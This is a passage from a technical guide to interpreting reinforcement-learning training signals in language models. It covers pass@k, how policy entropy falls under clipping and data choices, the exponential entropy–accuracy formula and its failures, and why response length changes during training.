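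During a warm-up on partial credit, two failing programs can get different scores because they pass different numbers of tests. The logged share of groups with identical scores can therefore change without any program passing every test, so a developer who wants the early sign has to compute the share from full passes.

### How the choice of metric makes a curve look abrupt

The same run can look sudden or gradual depending on the chart's axis. On a log-odds axis, the distance from 0.001% to 0.1% is the same as the distance from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%. A rise too small to see on an ordinary chart therefore takes up as much room as one that covers half of it. The speed-up still shows on a log-odds axis. In the first timetable, the initial tenfold rise takes 318 steps and the third takes only 32, although the two rises are the same size on that axis.

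Scoring only complete solutions also makes steady improvement in individual steps look like a long flat stretch followed by a jump. In Huang and colleagues' mathematical model, a problem needs $L$ correct steps in a row, and apart from lucky guesses, the average reward is close to the $L$-th power of a measure of how reliable each step is. For a task with 20 independent steps, per-step accuracies of 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% give success rates of 0.08%, 1.2%, 12% and 36%.

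*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents that take many actions in a row. The untrained model already gave each action in a successful attempt a reasonable probability, but the probability of the whole sequence was extremely low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, adds that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually.

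A smoother metric helps anticipate a jump but doesn't make the jump less real. A program that fails one test case is still wrong, and a cyberattack that needs 20 correct steps achieves little if the attacker gets only 15 right. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, rises earlier than average accuracy and matters more for an attacker with many tries. If every problem has the same success rate, pass@128 is about 1% at a success rate of 0.01%, 12% at 0.1% and 72% at 1%. Measuring pass@128 on 100 held-out problems takes 12,800 responses, about as many as 17 steps of the HAS run.

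## Finding out why policy entropy is falling

Unlike reward and counts of successes, which depend on right answers, policy entropy measures only how sure the model is of its next token. It falls in nearly every run that does nothing to prevent it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They also fit a formula that predicts accuracy from entropy. But several training settings can move entropy a long way with almost no effect on accuracy, so an engineer has to rule those out before treating the entropy curve as a sign of ability.

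### Confidence and advantage

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If a small update changes the logit of token $a$ by $\Delta z_a$, the entropy at that position changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when the update favours tokens that were already probable. Under one idealised training rule (the natural policy gradient), the logit change is the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage, which gives the result of Cui and colleagues:

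$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

Here $A(a)$ is the average advantage of the rollouts that use token $a$ at that point. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies $A(a)$ by the token's probability, but the same reasoning applies.

A position with only two possible tokens, at 90% and 10%, is enough to work through the cases. Its entropy is 0.325 nats. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the update for a single sampled token: its logit changes by $\eta A(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, and every other logit changes by $-\eta A$ times that token's own probability. With $\eta A$ equal to 0.5 for a good outcome and −0.5 for a bad one, the results are:

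| Sampled token | Outcome | New split | New entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (90%) | Good | 90.9 / 9.1 | 0.306 | −0.019 |
| Unlikely (10%) | Bad | 95.7 / 4.3 | 0.178 | −0.147 |
| Unlikely (10%) | Good | 78.5 / 21.5 | 0.520 | +0.195 |
| Likely (90%) | Bad | 89.1 / 10.9 | 0.345 | +0.020 |

Entropy falls when training rewards a likely token or penalizes an unlikely one, and it rises when training rewards an unlikely token or penalizes a likely one. When there are more than two tokens, *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) counts a token as unlikely if its probability is below the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. That sum is the chance that two independent draws would pick the same token.

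Sampling the unlikely token shifts the log-odds nine times as far as sampling the likely one, but happens one ninth as often. If both tokens lead to right answers equally often, the updates cancel on average and entropy tends to stay the same. If instead the likely token leads to a right answer 60% of the time and the unlikely one 40%, the average advantages are +0.04 and −0.36, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the expected update lowers entropy by about 0.007 nats. If the success rates are swapped, entropy rises by the same amount.

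Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage was high early in training, then declined but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. On this account, much of the early fall happens because the model's preferences were already mostly right before reinforcement learning began.

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured change in entropy exactly. Jin and colleagues could not reproduce this. In five training set-ups with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that both versions of the covariance generally had a small rank correlation with the actual change in entropy. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while real runs use AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to its past gradients. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the result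 holds for simple softmax policies but becomes much more complicated for transformers, where every position shares the same weights. The covariance account is therefore a good reason to expect entropy to trend downward, but it can't explain why entropy dropped at a particular step.

### Right and wrong responses

To find out which updates lower entropy, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on subsets of tokens chosen by the sign of their advantage. The model's entropy was about 0.37 before training. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage lowered it to 0.015, slightly below the 0.018 reached with ordinary GRPO. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantage raised it to 0.88. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages drive the fall in entropy.

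Their explanation is that likely tokens make up most of any response, so rewarding a response mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely. *STARE* (2026) gives the same explanation. It is incomplete, because in the two-token example likely tokens are sampled more often but get smaller updates, and the two effects cancel exactly. If likely tokens also lead to correct responses more often, the formula predicts that training only on wrong responses would lower entropy too, because likely tokens would appear in fewer of those responses and lose less probability.

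The missing part of the explanation may be that responses share weights. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that if the responses to a prompt have similar gradients and the wrong ones dominate the update, every response becomes less probable, including the right ones. By the same reasoning, training only on right responses would make every response more probable. That fits the Qwen results, but training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on non-positive advantages raised the average probability of both right and wrong responses, so the entropy rise may be specific to the model.

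In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the early fall in entropy mainly to wrong responses, which seems to contradict Jin and colleagues. The experiment by Jin and colleagues is better evidence about the cause, because they changed the updates themselves, while Deng, Chen and colleagues measured only where entropy fell. Wrong responses had higher entropy than right ones and lost it faster, but an update on right responses could produce that pattern by lowering entropy everywhere, with the largest drop where it was highest.

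Policy entropy can also fall because more responses are right, if right responses have lower entropy than wrong ones. Suppose right responses have an average entropy of 0.10 nats and wrong ones 0.20. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60% and neither average changes, policy entropy falls from 0.17 to 0.14 nats. This fall adds no information beyond what the training reward already provides.

### Clipping, updates per batch and data

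Clipping has two limits, by default a 20% rise and a 20% fall in a token's probability. The upper limit applies to tokens with a positive advantage and the lower limit to tokens with a negative one. A token at 90% can't reach the upper limit, because its probability can rise by at most a ninth, but a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore mainly blocks updates that raise entropy by rewarding unlikely tokens. The lower limit mostly stops unlikely tokens from losing more probability, which keeps entropy up.

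Neither limit has any effect if the software makes only one update per batch, because no probability has moved yet. Jin and colleagues therefore tested the limits with four updates per batch:

| Training setting | Final entropy | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| Four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% |
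| Four, upper limit 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Four, lower limit 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Four, lower limit 12% | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| Four, no clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| One update, 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1% |

Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% made the final entropy thirty times as high, while accuracy changed by one point. The comparison is slightly loose because each run's accuracy comes from its best checkpoint on the 2025 AIME and its entropy from its last step. Even so, an entropy difference between two runs with different clipping limits is almost no help in judging which model is better.

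The effect of a given limit also varies between runs. The same 28% limit raised entropy for Jin and colleagues, but when Deng and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-7B, entropy still fell early in training. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it in a *UloRL* experiment on a larger Qwen3 model, where parts of each response came from older versions of the model, and entropy exploded. *CE-GPPO* (2025) attributes such explosions to the lower limit, which can discard so many updates against unlikely, bad tokens that the model keeps exploring.

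Clipping changes entropy even when the reward gives the model nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random rewards and a 3-billion-parameter model on true ones, with three random seeds each. In both cases, clip-low raised entropy and clip-high lowered it.

Doing more updates per batch makes entropy change faster in whichever direction it is already moving. With two or four updates instead of one, entropy fell faster under the default limits and rose faster when the upper limit was 28%. The extra updates also raise the training reward, with little benefit on tests.

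The variety of the training problems also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues built smaller training sets from the 17,000 *DAPO* problems, either by random sampling or by taking the largest clusters of similar problems. With one update per batch, training on the full set ended at an entropy of 0.118, and training on either set of 1,246 problems ended at about 0.09. With 616 problems, entropy fell to 0.024 for the clustered set and 0.029 for the random one. Repetition may contribute as much as similarity, because a run that draws 256 problems per step uses all 616 in under three steps. The two smallest sets produced nearly the same entropy, but average accuracy was 45.1% with the clustered set and 41.2% with the random one.

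Some methods deliberately control entropy. When Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus that switched on below 0.2 nats, the run ended at 0.197. Cui and colleagues designed two methods that limit how much training updates the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library they used, reports that entropy under one of these methods levelled off at more than ten times its level under ordinary GRPO. When a run uses such a method, its entropy curve mostly reflects the method's target.

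### Tokens the model has already mastered

Du and colleagues, at Tencent, attribute the fall in entropy to a narrower group of tokens. They call a token mastered if it occurs in a correct response and the model gives it a probability of at least 99%. Entropy fell gradually when they trained three Qwen3 models in the ordinary way, but rose in all three when they left the mastered tokens out of the updates.

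The size of this effect is surprising, because the probability of a token near certainty barely changes. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) derives that, in general, confident tokens produce small updates. In the two-token example, rewarding a token at 99% lowers entropy by about 0.0005 nats, roughly a fortieth of the drop at 90%. Mastered tokens would have to be extremely numerous to lower entropy much through this route alone.

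The experiment's result has a second possible explanation. The same confident tokens also occur in wrong responses, where a negative advantage lowers their probability. Masking them only in right responses removes the updates that raise their probability and keeps those that lower it, so entropy could rise even if overtraining did not cause the fall. Masking them in all responses would distinguish the two explanations.

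A model can score higher without new knowledge by becoming more certain of tokens it has already mastered. If its certainty rises from 99% to 99.9% on every token of a 1,000-token response, the entropy per token falls from 0.056 to 0.008 nats, and the expected number of sampled tokens that differ from its most probable one falls from ten to one. If some of those ten were mistakes, accuracy under sampling rises even though the most probable token is the same at every position. Testing the checkpoints with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, helps to separate this effect from a change in the model's preferences.

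### The rising stage and the plateau stage

Deng and colleagues divide a run into a rising stage, when accuracy climbs quickly and entropy drops, and a plateau stage, when both change slowly. Their GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B was in the plateau stage by step 200.

In the rising stage, the tokens that lost the most entropy were unrelated to the mathematics, such as "ornament", "whim" and "flirt", while digits, operators and brackets became more frequent. Deng and colleagues also found that three kinds of defective response became much rarer: those with no marked final answer or several, those with garbled or repetitive text, and those that mixed languages.

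So entropy probably drops early and accuracy rises early because the model stops producing defective responses. This improves the model for users, but it is a poor reason to suspect a jump in reasoning. A developer can check for it by logging the share of responses with each defect. If those shares fall and level off along with entropy, the cleaner output probably accounts for a good part of the drop in entropy.

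In the plateau stage, more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. Learning was concentrated on a few high-entropy tokens, at points where the reasoning could go several ways. Numerals and mathematical symbols were slightly over-represented among the tokens that changed most.

An average over all tokens combines these two kinds of change. Suppose a response has 950 routine tokens and 50 at points of real choice:

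| | Entropy of routine tokens | Entropy at choice points | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.098 |
| After the output gets cleaner | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
| After the model settles its choices | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.060 |

The two later models have the same policy entropy. One writes more tidily but still varies its approach to the problem as much as before, while the other now rarely tries alternatives. Average entropy can also stay flat while the model's choices change. If the model switches to a different approach at every choice point and favours it as strongly as the old one, entropy stays the same, even if the new approach is much better.

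Besides mean entropy, the software can log the share of tokens with entropy above a fixed level, such as 0.5 nats. This share distinguishes the two later models in the table. It stays at 5% for the first model. For the second, it drops to zero if entropy falls evenly across all the choice points. Logging entropy separately for right and wrong responses removes the effect of a changing success rate.

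### What to record

The settings below take up a few lines in a run's configuration file, and the software can calculate the remaining items from data it already has. A change in entropy is worth comparing with held-out accuracy, as a possible sign of new ability, only if none of these settings and items explains it.

| Record | Change in the entropy curve it can explain |
|---|---|
| Upper and lower clipping limits | A faster or slower fall, or a rise, in runs with several updates per batch |
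| Updates per batch and learning rate | Faster movement in whichever direction entropy was already going |
| Number of training problems, their variety and the passes made through them | A much lower final level when the set is small |
| Steps at which the mix of problems changed | A sudden shift at the switch, because problems the model fails tend to have higher entropy |
| Entropy bonus, entropy target or masked tokens | A flat curve near the target, or a rise |
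| Sampling temperature, and whether the entropy calculation uses it | A sudden shift with no change in the model (a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33 nats at temperature 1 and 0.12 at 0.6) |
| Averaging method and response length | A drift when long responses get longer or more common |
| Entropy in right and in wrong responses | A fall that only mirrors the rising reward |
| Share of malformed, garbled and mixed-language responses | The steep fall at the start of a run |
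| Share of tokens above a fixed entropy | Whether a fall comes from routine tokens or from points of choice |

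## Using entropy to estimate held-out performance

If the clipping limits, the training data and the share of garbled responses do not explain a fall in entropy, the fall may reflect a real gain in ability. Cui and colleagues claim that in runs without entropy control, entropy tracks held-out accuracy closely enough to predict final accuracy. Later experiments have narrowed that claim considerably.

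### The exponential formula

The formula relates held-out accuracy $R$ to policy entropy $H$, in nats:

$$R = -a\,\exp(H) + b$$

The analyst fits the constants $a$ and $b$ to the run. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and since $\exp(0) = 1$, it equals $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues treat this value as the run's maximum accuracy. They found the formula empirically, by plotting accuracy against entropy.

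Two readings are enough for a rough fit. Suppose accuracy is 30% when entropy is 0.8 nats and 45% when it is 0.4. The exponentials of the entropies are 2.226 and 1.492, so $a = 0.15 / 0.734 = 0.204$, and $b = 0.30 + 0.204 \times 2.226 = 0.755$.

| Entropy (nats) | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30.0% (used for the fit) |
| 0.4 | 45.0% (used for the fit) |
| 0.2 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.9% |
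| 0 | 55.1% |

A straight line through the same two readings would reach 60% at zero entropy, so the shape of the curve affects the estimate when the readings are far from zero entropy.

This ceiling is much less sensitive to noise than the ceiling of the log-sigmoid law. If the second reading had been 47% instead of 45%, the ceiling would be about three points higher. In the earlier log-sigmoid example, an error of 1.3 points moved the ceiling by 20 points. Entropy can't go below zero, so the end of the curve is a short, known distance away, whereas compute has no such limit. The forecast still assumes that the run will follow the same curve until entropy reaches zero.

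Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, in mathematics and programming, and tested accuracy every four steps. They report that two coefficients were enough to describe a curve of more than 200 measurements. Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with two other algorithms that calculate advantages differently gave the same curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, $a$ and $b$ also changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, and Cui and colleagues propose using this to predict the ceiling of a large model from runs on small ones. But their plots show a line fitted to all the sizes they trained, which is an easier test than predicting a size left out of the fit.

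### Forecasting from the first 36 steps

To test the formula's forecasts, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, about 15% of each run, and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps. The fit used only about nine accuracy readings. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. At the final step, the errors were 0.5 and 1.9 points, respectively. These errors are smaller than the sampling error of a single reading on 500 problems.

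The forecast was easier than it looks from these numbers. If the Qwen2.5 runs followed the average for all 11 models, less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy came after step 36. In a run that gains 20 points overall, predicting no change after that step would be off by less than five points. The forecast's error of about one point is still better.

The formula also contains no time variable, so predicting the accuracy at step 200 requires the entropy at step 200, which nobody knows at step 36. At step 36, the formula can forecast only the accuracy ceiling. An analyst who waits and reads the later entropy from the log can estimate accuracy at that point, which is useful between evaluations but gives no early warning.

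A good fit within one run is also weak evidence that entropy itself is informative about accuracy. A third of the way through training, the average run had already gone through 94% of its total entropy loss and 93% of its total accuracy gain. Two curves that both move quickly and then level off will give a smooth line when plotted against each other, and the step number might predict accuracy just as well. Zhang and colleagues also saw accuracy rise as entropy fell in their RLVR runs, but this evidence has the same weakness. Testing whether entropy itself matters requires runs in which it does not simply follow training progress.

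### Runs in which entropy stays high

Jin and colleagues created such runs with adaptive entropy regularisation, which adds an entropy bonus to the training objective only when entropy is below a threshold. The method makes the bonus slightly stronger after each step below the threshold and weaker after each step above it. They set the threshold at 0.366 nats, which was Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy before training, measured on its responses to 1,000 training prompts.

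Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the threshold. By the formula, accuracy should have ended roughly where it started, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME trended upward and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had risen quickly and then levelled off. The final average across five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% without it, so keeping entropy up didn't reduce accuracy, though it didn't help much on this model either.

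The results that Jin and colleagues list for their other runs allow a broader check. The untrained model had an entropy of 0.366 and an average accuracy of 20.4%, and ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch ended at 0.018 and 45.0%. Fitting the formula to these two points gives $a = 0.58$ and $b = 1.04$. The fitted curve then predicts the accuracy of the other runs from their final entropy:

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy from the formula | Measured accuracy |
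|---|---|---|---|
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.7% | 44.8% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| Clip-Cov, one of the entropy controls by Cui and colleagues | 0.209 | 32.5% | 45.0% |
| Adaptive regularisation, threshold 0.366 | 0.309 | 25.0% | 45.4% |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 28% | 0.539 | 4.6% | 44.0% |

Pairing best-checkpoint accuracies with last-step entropies can't explain errors of 20 or 40 points. Other values of $a$ and $b$ wouldn't help either, because the run with the raised clipping limit ended with a higher entropy than the untrained model. Any version of the formula in which accuracy falls as entropy rises would predict an accuracy below 20.4% for that run.

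The formula also fails for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods that Cui and colleagues propose to counter entropy collapse. Both kept entropy well above its level under ordinary GRPO, so the formula predicts lower scores. Yet average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.4% and 40.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.8% to 50.3% and 52.2% on the 32-billion-parameter version. The ceiling $b-a$ therefore applies to a particular training method, and a different method can exceed it with the same model and data. Cui and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning has no fixed limit of this kind. Jin and colleagues found no gain from either method on their model, so it is unclear how often higher entropy helps.

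Cui and colleagues claim the relation only for runs "without intervention", and caution that it may not hold universally, since groups that used other models or trained on responses from other sources saw different entropy patterns. Even this restriction is too loose, because the run with one update per batch had no entropy control and the fitted curve still underestimated its performance by more than five points. It is safest to assume that the formula describes only one run under one set of settings, and that the analyst has to refit it whenever the clipping limits, the updates per batch or the data change.

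*Exploration vs Exploitation* examines whether entropy affects performance and cites conflicting results. Some researchers improved scores by explicitly training models to lower their entropy, while others did so by preventing entropy from collapsing. Both results could hold if lower entropy makes a model's output less noisy early in training but limits what it can learn later.

### Correlations on different benchmarks

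Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance, which are negative when models with lower entropy tend to score higher:

| Benchmark | Correlation with avg@64 | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| MATH-500 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | +0.57 |
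| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

These figures probably compare finished models that Jin and colleagues trained in different ways, not checkpoints from a single run. Repeating the calculation on the 19 trained models for which they list both entropy and scores gives −0.86 for LiveCodeBench and +0.43 for AIME 2024, close to the published values, though it gives +0.79 for IF-Eval. If the figures do compare finished models, they are consistent with the usual pattern within a run, where accuracy rises while entropy falls. They show that lower entropy is almost no guide to average accuracy in mathematics when comparing two runs with different settings.

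Entropy predicted scores on LiveCodeBench well, although all the training was in mathematics. The five models with entropy below 0.025 scored between 10.7% and 12.4%, and the five above 0.3 scored between 3.6% and 7.4%, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model. This is probably because one wrong token can break a program, so a model that rarely samples unlikely tokens does better on a single attempt. That would also explain why the correlation nearly vanishes for pass@64, where one success in 64 attempts is enough. On IF-Eval, high-entropy models generally followed instructions better, so applying the relationship from LiveCodeBench would have ranked the models backwards.

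On the mathematics benchmarks, all five correlations between entropy and pass@64 are positive, so models with higher entropy tended to solve more of the problems at least once. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy is strongly related to how varied a model's responses are, and pass@k rewards variety. Entropy is therefore a better sign of coverage than of average accuracy, at least in mathematics. A model with low entropy can have a good average score but be able to solve fewer of the problems.

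Low entropy also means high confidence, and a model can become more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both were more probable and the gap between them was smaller. Jin and colleagues found that this overconfidence got worse when they reversed the sign of the entropy bonus to push entropy down, and that an ordinary bonus reduced it.

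### Early collapse in long runs

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that entropy matters for the final result. The Skywork AI group trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought, using one, two or four updates per batch, and tracked scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on LiveCodeBench. With two or four updates, entropy fell to very small values early in training, after which test scores stopped improving consistently. With one update, entropy declined gradually, and scores rose more slowly but ended higher. The one-update model reached 69.2% on the 2024 AIME after 2,700 steps.

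Using more updates per batch usually leaves fewer prompts for each update, which makes it noisier. To separate the effect of the extra updates from that of the noise, He and colleagues ran versions with one update per batch and the same small number of prompts per update. Entropy did not collapse in these runs, and given enough steps they beat the runs with more updates per batch. The remaining difference was that the extra updates used responses from an older version of the model.

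That leaves open whether the entropy collapse hurt performance or was only a symptom of training on old responses. One experiment suggests that the collapse hurt performance. He and colleagues added adaptive entropy control, with a target of 0.2 nats, to a run with four updates per batch. The collapse disappeared and test scores improved, even though the run still trained on old responses. But entropy remained unstable, and they advise against the method when the number of updates is large.

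These results seem to conflict with those of Jin and colleagues, whose runs with one and four updates scored within a point of each other despite very different entropies. Differences in how the two groups measured success may partly explain this. Jin and colleagues compared each run's best checkpoint, so stalling after an early peak did not lower a run's score. He and colleagues followed their runs for longer, and the harm from an early collapse appeared late. The two groups also used different models and data.

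The size of the penalty isn't known precisely. He et al. show curves and describe faster entropy collapse as "generally" going with worse results, and the two AIME tests are small.

A collapse tends to limit later learning for the same reason that rare successes delay a jump. Suppose a model has two ways to continue at some point in a problem, and 16 rollouts reach that point:

| Probability of the less likely option | Entropy at that point | Groups in which at least one rollout tries it |
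|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 1.6% |

If the less likely option is better, a model that picks it 0.1% of the time will almost never learn this. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes a similar theoretical result, that entropy limits the size of the gradient in runs without entropy control.

A collapsed model is therefore unlikely to recover through the reward alone, but it may recover if something else raises entropy. In Jin et al.'s run with adaptive regularisation, entropy rose again after its sharp early drop and accuracy kept improving, though that run had spent little time at low entropy. Raising the sampling temperature could also help, because it makes unlikely tokens more common. He et al. compared temperatures from the start of training. At 0.6, entropy fell close to zero within about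 100 steps and learning then stagnated. At 1.0, test accuracy was lower early on but improved more in the end.

### Entropy at the start of a new line of reasoning

If learning is concentrated at high-entropy tokens, their entropy may be more informative than the average over all tokens. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", had consistently higher entropy than other tokens, as did passages in which the model checked or corrected itself. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that training only on the roughly 20% of tokens with the highest entropy could match or beat training on all of them.

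Skywork AI applies this idea by picking checkpoints based on their entropy at critical tokens, such as a "Wait" that opens a new stretch of reasoning. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* describes a strong correlation between this entropy and reasoning performance on validation problems, and Skywork AI uses it to distinguish models that can reason from models that only imitate the style of reasoning. This is probably because a model that has only picked up the habit of writing "Wait" does so almost automatically, while a model that is weighing alternatives has several plausible ways to continue.

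Such a difference would barely show in policy entropy. If a response of 1,000 tokens contains three critical tokens and their entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.2 nats, the average over the response falls by only 0.0024 nats. Measuring the three tokens separately requires no extra rollouts. At 1,024 rollouts per step, as in Skywork AI's training, each step would provide about 3,000 such tokens, enough to estimate their average entropy to within a few hundredths of a nat.

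The evidence is still narrow because it comes from the developer's own training of one 38-billion-parameter model that reasons about images, with mathematics as the training subject. The measure also depends on a chosen list of critical words, which may not suit a model that marks changes of direction differently. Training could also change how often the model writes "Wait", so that later measurements cover a different kind of moment in the reasoning. To estimate accuracy and not just rank checkpoints, a developer would have to fix the word list in advance, calibrate the measure against accuracy on some runs and check it on others.

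### What a fast fall, a plateau and a rise can indicate

A fast fall in entropy at the start of a run is normal and usually coincides with rising accuracy, though much of that gain may come from cleaner output. The fall is best judged against earlier runs under the same settings. If entropy falls much faster than in those runs, possible causes include stale responses, a low sampling temperature and narrow training data, and the run is likely to stall early. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* adds numerical precision as a possible cause, because some reported collapses may have been artefacts of how the software rounds numbers. A fall can also be harmless. Verma describes runs in which low entropy was "productive sharpening", which he could recognise only by also looking at validation scores.

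A fast fall in policy entropy is a safety reason to evaluate early. Most of the gain in accuracy tends to come while entropy is dropping, so evenly spaced evaluations will miss much of it. A fast fall is not evidence of a jump in capability, because entropy falls the same way in runs with ordinary progress.

The meaning of an entropy plateau depends on its level and on whether anything is holding entropy there. If entropy levels off near zero without entropy control, little further gain is likely under the same settings. With $a = 0.204$, as in the worked example, the formula $a(\exp(H)-1)$ puts the remaining gain at about one point when entropy is 0.05. But if the run uses a method with an entropy target, the plateau shows only that the method works. *EntroPIC* (2025), for instance, keeps entropy at a chosen level by continually adjusting the weight of good and bad responses in the update.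 He et al. saw steady improvement on the 2024 AIME while entropy control kept entropy from falling below about 0.2 nats. A capability jump could happen in such a run with no visible change in entropy, so a flat curve is not a reason to skip an evaluation.

A sustained rise in entropy is often a sign of trouble. He and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with entropy bonuses of five strengths. With the four strongest, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, and with the weakest it fell towards zero. The same bonus can also have different effects on different data. In two runs with identical settings but different sets of mathematics problems, entropy fell steadily in one and rose steadily in the other. Reading a few responses is a quick way to check whether the model has started to produce gibberish. Even when the text stays readable, high entropy doesn't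 guarantee progress. In one of Verma's runs, entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

Entropy can also rise for a good reason. Rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy, so a model that starts to succeed with an approach it rarely used should become less certain until that approach becomes its usual one. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports that rare solutions do coincide with higher entropy during training. If entropy and training reward rise together while the responses remain readable, the model may be switching methods. This would be the most promising entropy pattern as an early sign of a jump, but it is untested as a predictor. An engineer who sees it could check whether the newly successful responses share an approach that earlier ones lacked, and evaluate the checkpoint if they do.

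## Finding out why responses get longer or shorter

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer as its scores rose, and many people took this as evidence that the model was learning new reasoning skills, such as checking its own work. That is probably right in some runs, but length also depends on how the training loss weights long responses, the token limit, any reward or penalty for length, and how the starting model writes. Each of these can change response length a lot while accuracy stays the same.

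### Longer reasoning that solves more problems

Suppose a model answers a problem briefly half of the time, with a 30% success rate, and at length the other half, with a 50% success rate. The overall success rate is 40% and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.49, so the average normalized advantage is +0.20 for a long response and −0.20 for a short one. Training makes long responses more common, and average response length rises because longer reasoning succeeds more often.

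Longer reasoning helps in many cases. The finished model in the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* scored 76.0% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, with responses averaging 1,272 tokens. When Skywork AI changed the prompt so that the model skipped its reasoning, it scored 68.9% and its responses averaged 263 tokens. Accuracy also rose from 61.6% to 76.0% as Skywork AI raised the token limit from 1,024 to 16,384. This is weaker evidence because a low limit cuts some responses off, which is probably why the model did worse with a 1,024-token limit than with no reasoning.

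The benefit of longer responses depends on the difficulty of the problems. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model twice, with limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the version trained with the higher limit wrote 4,151 tokens on average and scored 73.2%, against 2,622 tokens and 65.3% for the other. On the easier MATH-500, it also wrote about 60% more but scored only 0.5 points higher (95.0% against 94.5%).

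### How dividing by length changes the incentive

Because the original GRPO divides by response length, response $i$ adds to the update

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$. In a group of eight with two right answers, the weights are:

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, 500 tokens | Weight per token, 5,000 tokens |
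|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +0.0035 | +0.00035 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0012 | −0.00012 |

GRPO penalises each token of a wrong 5,000-token answer a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 500-token answer.

Policy-gradient training maximises the average of a score $f(o)$ by multiplying the gradient of each response's log-probability by $f(o)$. GRPO multiplies it by $A/|o|$, so the update favours responses as if their score were $A/|o|$ instead of $A$. Among wrong answers, this favours longer ones, and among right answers, it favours shorter ones.

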